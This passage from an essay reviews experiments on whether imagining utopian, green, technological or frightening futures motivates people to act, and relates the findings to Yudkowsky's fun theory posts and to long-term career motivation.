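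The review also reports that picturing the present first and a utopia second lowered motivation and made people more satisfied with their society. Kashima and Fernando's summary compares this group only with the other two, so the reversed order may have removed the benefit of utopian thinking without doing further harm. Either way, a writer who wants readers to act should probably not end the story in the utopia. William Morris's *News from Nowhere* ends with its narrator waking up in his own century.

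These experiments made the task easy in one respect, because everyone wrote about a society of their own choosing and so presumably liked it, but their ideals may have been incompatible. In *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) analysed seven datasets from the United States and Australia and found that liberal and conservative Americans engaged in somewhat more utopian thinking than those in the centre. If each person works harder for a private utopia, their efforts may partly cancel out, as when one campaigns to take religion out of schools and another to bring it back.

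### Green cities and robot cities

Fun theory depends on people responding to a future that somebody else describes. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues tested two such descriptions. One described an ecologically friendly city with clean energy, plenty of room for plants and animals, and just enough to share so that nobody was poor. The other described a technologically advanced city where computers and robots met almost every human need and desire and everyone was wealthy. Participants imagined life in one of these cities and wrote a few sentences about it, while a control group described an ordinary day.

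In the first study, which had 124 participants, the three groups did not differ reliably in their average motivation to change society, criticise it or escape from it. Differences appeared only when the researchers accounted for how much people liked the city they had read about. People who liked the green city more were more motivated to change society, while liking the robot city made no clear difference.

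This study also measured behaviour by giving each participant a one-dollar bonus, any part of which they could donate to four charities. People who liked the green city more were more likely to give to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, and again the robot city showed no such pattern. But only about 22 of the 82 people who read about either city gave the Sierra Club anything. The same test was run for all four charities, and the result was clearly significant for only one.

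Another problem with using people's liking for a city to explain their motivation is that the researchers could randomly assign which city people read about, but not whether they liked it. A keen environmentalist will probably like the green city and may have been giving to the Sierra Club for years. Her donation would then reflect what she already cared about rather than any effect of the description.

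The second study, with 288 participants, is better evidence because the randomly assigned groups differed. People who had read about the green city were more likely than either of the other groups to say they would do things like sign an environmental petition. The measure favoured the green city, since the researchers didn't ask the robot-city group whether they would support medical research. But they also asked how hard people tried to improve the economy and their own quality of life, and the robot-city group did not score higher on those questions.

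Fernando and colleagues explain the difference partly by participative efficacy, the belief that ordinary people can help bring a society about. People rated it higher for the green city than for the robot city. Almost anyone can plant a tree or join a campaign, but few people can design a robot. The 2019 review adds that many people expect technology to advance whatever they do. Someone who thinks experts will build the robot city anyway can want it very much and still see no reason to work for it.

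This result counts against fun theory less than it appears to, because the robot city is a poor sample of the theory's futures, which include new senses, growing minds and lives of many centuries. Machines that satisfy almost every desire are close to what Yudkowsky warned against, and participants rated life in the robot city as less warm than their own lives. They may have noticed that it lacked friendship and worthwhile challenges. A fairer test would describe a place like the boatbuilder's settlement, where people do difficult things together and the same technology stays in the background.

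There is some reason to expect this version to do better. Paul Bain and others studied people's reactions to a variety of possible future societies. According to Fernando and colleagues' review, only the prospect of a more caring and moral society consistently made people want to support a change. Maximum abundance may not attract people much. Kashima and Fernando describe a survey that asked people around the world to rate their ideal society from 0 to 100 on qualities such as freedom, friendliness and technological progress. The national averages ranged from about 61 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico.

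A warmer description of a good future still wouldn't tell a reader how to help bring it about. She might love the idea of sailing at the age of three hundred but have no way to help anyone live that long. If participative efficacy matters as much as these results suggest, fun theory needs to show people how they can contribute to a good future as well as describe one they would like.

### Hope, fear and thinking about the present

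Perhaps imagining a frightening future would motivate people as well as imagining an attractive one. *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in experiments with 413 and 440 Americans who accepted that human activity was at least partly responsible for climate change. One group imagined a future where people had dealt with climate change, and another imagined one where they hadn't. Participants chose three pictures that suited that future, such as a thriving or a dying coral reef, and wrote about it for at least three minutes. They then said whether they intended to take actions such as protesting, donating and saving energy.

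In the first experiment, imagining the good future raised intentions significantly compared with a control group that imagined nothing, but imagining the bad one did not. In the second, imagining the bad future clearly raised intentions compared with the control group, and the total effect of imagining the good one was no longer significant.

Daysh and colleagues attribute this to hope and fear. In both experiments, people who imagined the good future felt more hope, and more hopeful people intended to do more. In the second experiment, imagining it also made people less afraid, and people who were less afraid intended to do less. Compared with the group that imagined nothing, the estimated gain through hope was 0.11 points on a seven-point scale and the estimated loss through fear was 0.12, so the two nearly cancelled. The bad future raised fear and lowered hope, but its effect through fear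 was significant only in the second experiment.

The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the total effects, because the researchers assigned which future people imagined but not whether they felt hope or fear. Frightened people may have intended to do more because they already took climate change more seriously.

The second experiment also had a group that thought about the present state of the climate. Their intentions were almost the same as those of people who imagined the bad future, and slightly stronger than those of people who imagined the good one. The benefit of imagining the future may therefore come mainly from thinking about the climate for a few minutes.

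Bleh, Masson and colleagues tested this possibility in a larger study, *The vision approach to social change*, with 3,264 people in Germany and Austria. Two groups imagined a society based on justice, sustainability, participation and solidarity. One then gave reasons why such a society could exist, and the other gave reasons why it couldn't. A third group considered how far their present society had these qualities, and a control group described a typical day.

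The table gives the results of these experiments on one scale, in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. Each figure shows how far a group's intentions to act were above those of people who had imagined nothing or described their own day. An increase of 0.46 would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to above about two thirds of it.

| What people thought about | Daysh and colleagues, first experiment | Daysh and colleagues, second experiment | Bleh and colleagues, three experiments combined |
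|---|---|---|---|
| A good future | 0.31 | 0.19 (may be chance) | 0.46 if they argued it was possible, 0.32 if they argued it was impossible |
| The present | not tested | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| A bad future | 0.14 (may be chance) | 0.43 | not tested |

In the German and Austrian experiments, thinking about the present produced about two thirds of the largest effect. Imagining a better society added just 0.15 of a standard deviation, and only when people then argued that it was possible. Those who argued that it was impossible were no more willing to act than those who had thought about the present.

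This comparison slightly understates what an ideal can do. Bleh and colleagues asked the third group whether their society gave everyone a good life and lived in harmony with nature. That is hard to answer without some idea of such a society, so this group had an ideal to compare the present with, though nobody asked them to picture it. But Daysh and colleagues gave their group no such list of ideals, and thinking about the present still worked well.

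Imagining a good society had more effect on which policies people supported. People who imagined the society and argued that it was possible supported policies for social and ecological change 0.30 standard deviations more than the control group. For those who thought about the present, the difference was only 0.07, which could be chance. Perhaps noticing a problem is enough to make people want to act, but they need some idea of what would be better before they support a particular solution.

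Long tasks can bias such experiments, because people who don't care about the subject give up. In the first of Bleh and colleagues' three experiments, about a third of the people assigned to imagine a possible better society dropped out, compared with 15% of the control group. The researchers balanced the tasks better in the other two. Dropout was similar across groups in those experiments, and the effect on intentions did not shrink.

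Not every study has found an effect. Saxena's master's thesis, which had 275 participants, tested whether envisioning a sustainable future makes people more willing to accept environmental policies, and the results contradicted earlier findings. One such failure shouldn't count for much, because an experiment with 275 people split into two equal groups would miss a true effect of 0.30 standard deviations about three times in ten.

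These experiments support the modest claim that picturing a good society can make people more willing to act, though they can become willing without it. This fits Yudkowsky's example of someone whose purpose begins with seeing an old woman. That person needs to know what is wrong, and perhaps to believe that it could be different, but doesn't need to know how people would spend their days in a world without ageing.

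### Daydreams that take the place of work

Some of Oettingen's research suggests that imagining an attractive future can do harm. In 2011, Heather Barry Kappes and Oettingen reported experiments in which positive fantasies about an ideal future left people with less energy than other kinds of thinking about the future did. Someone who has already enjoyed a success in her imagination may feel less need to achieve it. Mental contrasting is the proposed remedy, because thinking about the obstacles reminds her that she hasn't achieved it yet.

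This is hard to reconcile with the finding that writing about a utopia makes people more willing to change society. The two lines of research may have measured different things. Saying that you intend to go to a protest takes almost no energy, so a person who feels relaxed after imagining a perfect society could still tick "likely" and then stay at home on the day. Another possibility is that private successes are easier to enjoy in advance than changes in society. A man can daydream about winning a prize until he half feels he has won it, but he will find it harder to feel that poverty has ended when he passes a beggar on the way to work.

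In "Seduced by Imagination", a post from the fun theory sequence, Yudkowsky shares the worry about fantasy and warns about vivid pictures of a better world. He thinks the danger is greatest just after someone has suffered a blow, when the real world hurts most and the imaginary one is most tempting. He therefore advises against using the laws of fun to invent an extremely seductive utopia and write stories about it. He thinks people need enough fun theory to justify hope, but not a vision so detailed that it takes energy away from creating a good future.

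One reader recognised the problem from growing up so absorbed in films, books and games that the characters felt more real than people did. This is what Levitas meant by compensation, and it developed over years, which may be why short experiments haven't found it.

Yudkowsky and Oettingen give almost opposite advice. Oettingen wants people to compare the future they desire with the present. Yudkowsky thinks that comparison makes people feel how badly off they are, so he suggests comparing the present with the past and noticing how far humanity has come. His advice would probably make people feel better, but it might also make them do less. In the 2018 experiments, people who became more willing to change society also became less satisfied with it. If that dissatisfaction helps to motivate them, comparing the present with a worse past could weaken their motivation.

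The experiments measured satisfaction with society, while Yudkowsky worries about people losing interest in their own lives, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. A woman can be angry about the air in her city and still enjoy her work and her marriage. It may be sensible to compare society with something better and one's own life with something worse, though it is doubtful that people can keep the two comparisons separate.

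Yudkowsky's other remedy is to keep hopes vague. In "Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises", he argues that a vague but justified hope may be more enjoyable than knowing exactly what is coming. "Seduced by Imagination" adds that a rational view of the future ought to be vague anyway, because people know so little about it. Someone who follows this advice expects life to get better without trying to picture how.

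The experiments provide little evidence on whether vague hopes motivate people better than vivid ones, because neither team compared the two. The participants who read about the green and robot cities had to imagine them as vividly as possible, and Daysh and colleagues used pictures to encourage detail. Researchers could test this by describing the same society to one group in a paragraph and to another in a long story, then seeing which group did more to bring that society about over the following month.

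There is better evidence that hope motivates people more when they have reasons for it. Bleh and colleagues found that people who gave reasons why a better society was possible were more willing to act than people who gave reasons why it wasn't. The difference was only 0.14 of a standard deviation, perhaps because both groups had imagined the society first, and those who argued against it may still have believed in it.

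Some readers doubted that vagueness would work for everyone. One suggested describing concrete, rather primitive pleasures, the human equivalent of giving a monkey a million bananas. People could feel the appeal of these and then reason that the real future would be better still. Another thought that abstract descriptions might satisfy a small group of researchers but would never win over the public, who would want to hear about their health, their marriages and a grandfather's dementia. The second reader seems right, and improvements like these are close to the first of Karnofsky's imagined worlds, the present without cancer. There is also little risk that people will lose themselves in daydreams about a cure for dementia.

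### From a few minutes to a career

Fun theory's claim about motivation concerns work that may take decades, but the experiments questioned people minutes after they had imagined something, mostly about what they intended to do. In *Greens or space invaders*, the only behaviour measured was giving away part of a dollar. People who intend to join a campaign may never join, and those who do may leave within a year.

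Climate change also differs as a cause from the far future. Many participants could expect to live to see some effects of climate policy, and they could all name something to do about climate change. Very few people can expect to meet anyone who will be alive in a thousand years. Fernando and colleagues mention distance as one possible reason the robot city failed to motivate people, who may have thought they would never live to see it.

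The same caution applies to messages about artificial intelligence, which none of these experiments tested. A frightening message might work differently where ordinary people see little they could do. In both experiments by Daysh and colleagues, fear was more closely associated than hope with stronger intentions to act, but participants could save energy or sign a petition the same day. Someone equally afraid of a technology that a few companies control may stop reading about it.

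In the discussion of Yudkowsky's posts, the evidence about what motivates people to do long-run work is a handful of personal accounts, and they support different answers. One reader of "Seduced by Imagination" said that Yudkowsky and a few other writers had persuaded them to look forward to the future. Another had been bored after university and was trying out Japanese, the piano and the foundations of mathematics when the idea of creating a safe and powerful AI gave their life a focus. This reader spent no time on specific stories about a better world, preferring to expect something surprising, and found enough motivation in an abstract cause and work that was enjoyable in itself.

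Such accounts show that people can have either motive, but not how common each one is. Readers who had reached this point in a long series about good futures probably liked thinking about them. People are also unreliable judges of their own motives. A researcher may say she works for future generations even though she would have left years ago if she hadn't liked her colleagues.

A commenter in the same discussion thought a detailed prediction might help get people interested, but doubted that anyone who needed such predictions to stay motivated would contribute much beyond money. This is harsh, but the distinction between starting work and continuing it is useful. A vivid description might persuade a student to apply for a job. After that, she will spend most of her days on emails, failed experiments and meetings, and her reasons for staying may have more to do with her salary, her friends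 and whether the work is going well. By Yudkowsky's own account of a good life, interesting problems and other people should motivate her more than a picture of the distant future.

An experiment on whether imagining a good future changes people's careers would be very difficult to run. Suppose that 1% of people would normally take up work on long-run problems, and that an attractive picture of the future raised this to 1.2%. That increase of a fifth would matter a great deal to a small field. But researchers would need to follow about 85,000 participants for years to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

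A cheaper study could start with a few hundred people who are about to begin such work. Researchers could ask how often and how vividly they picture a good future and how afraid they are of a bad one, then see who was still doing the work five years later. The results wouldn't prove that picturing a good future made people stay, because commitment to the work might lead people to think about the future more. But if those who never pictured a good future were just as likely to stay as everyone else, it would be hard to argue that people need to picture one in order to work for it.
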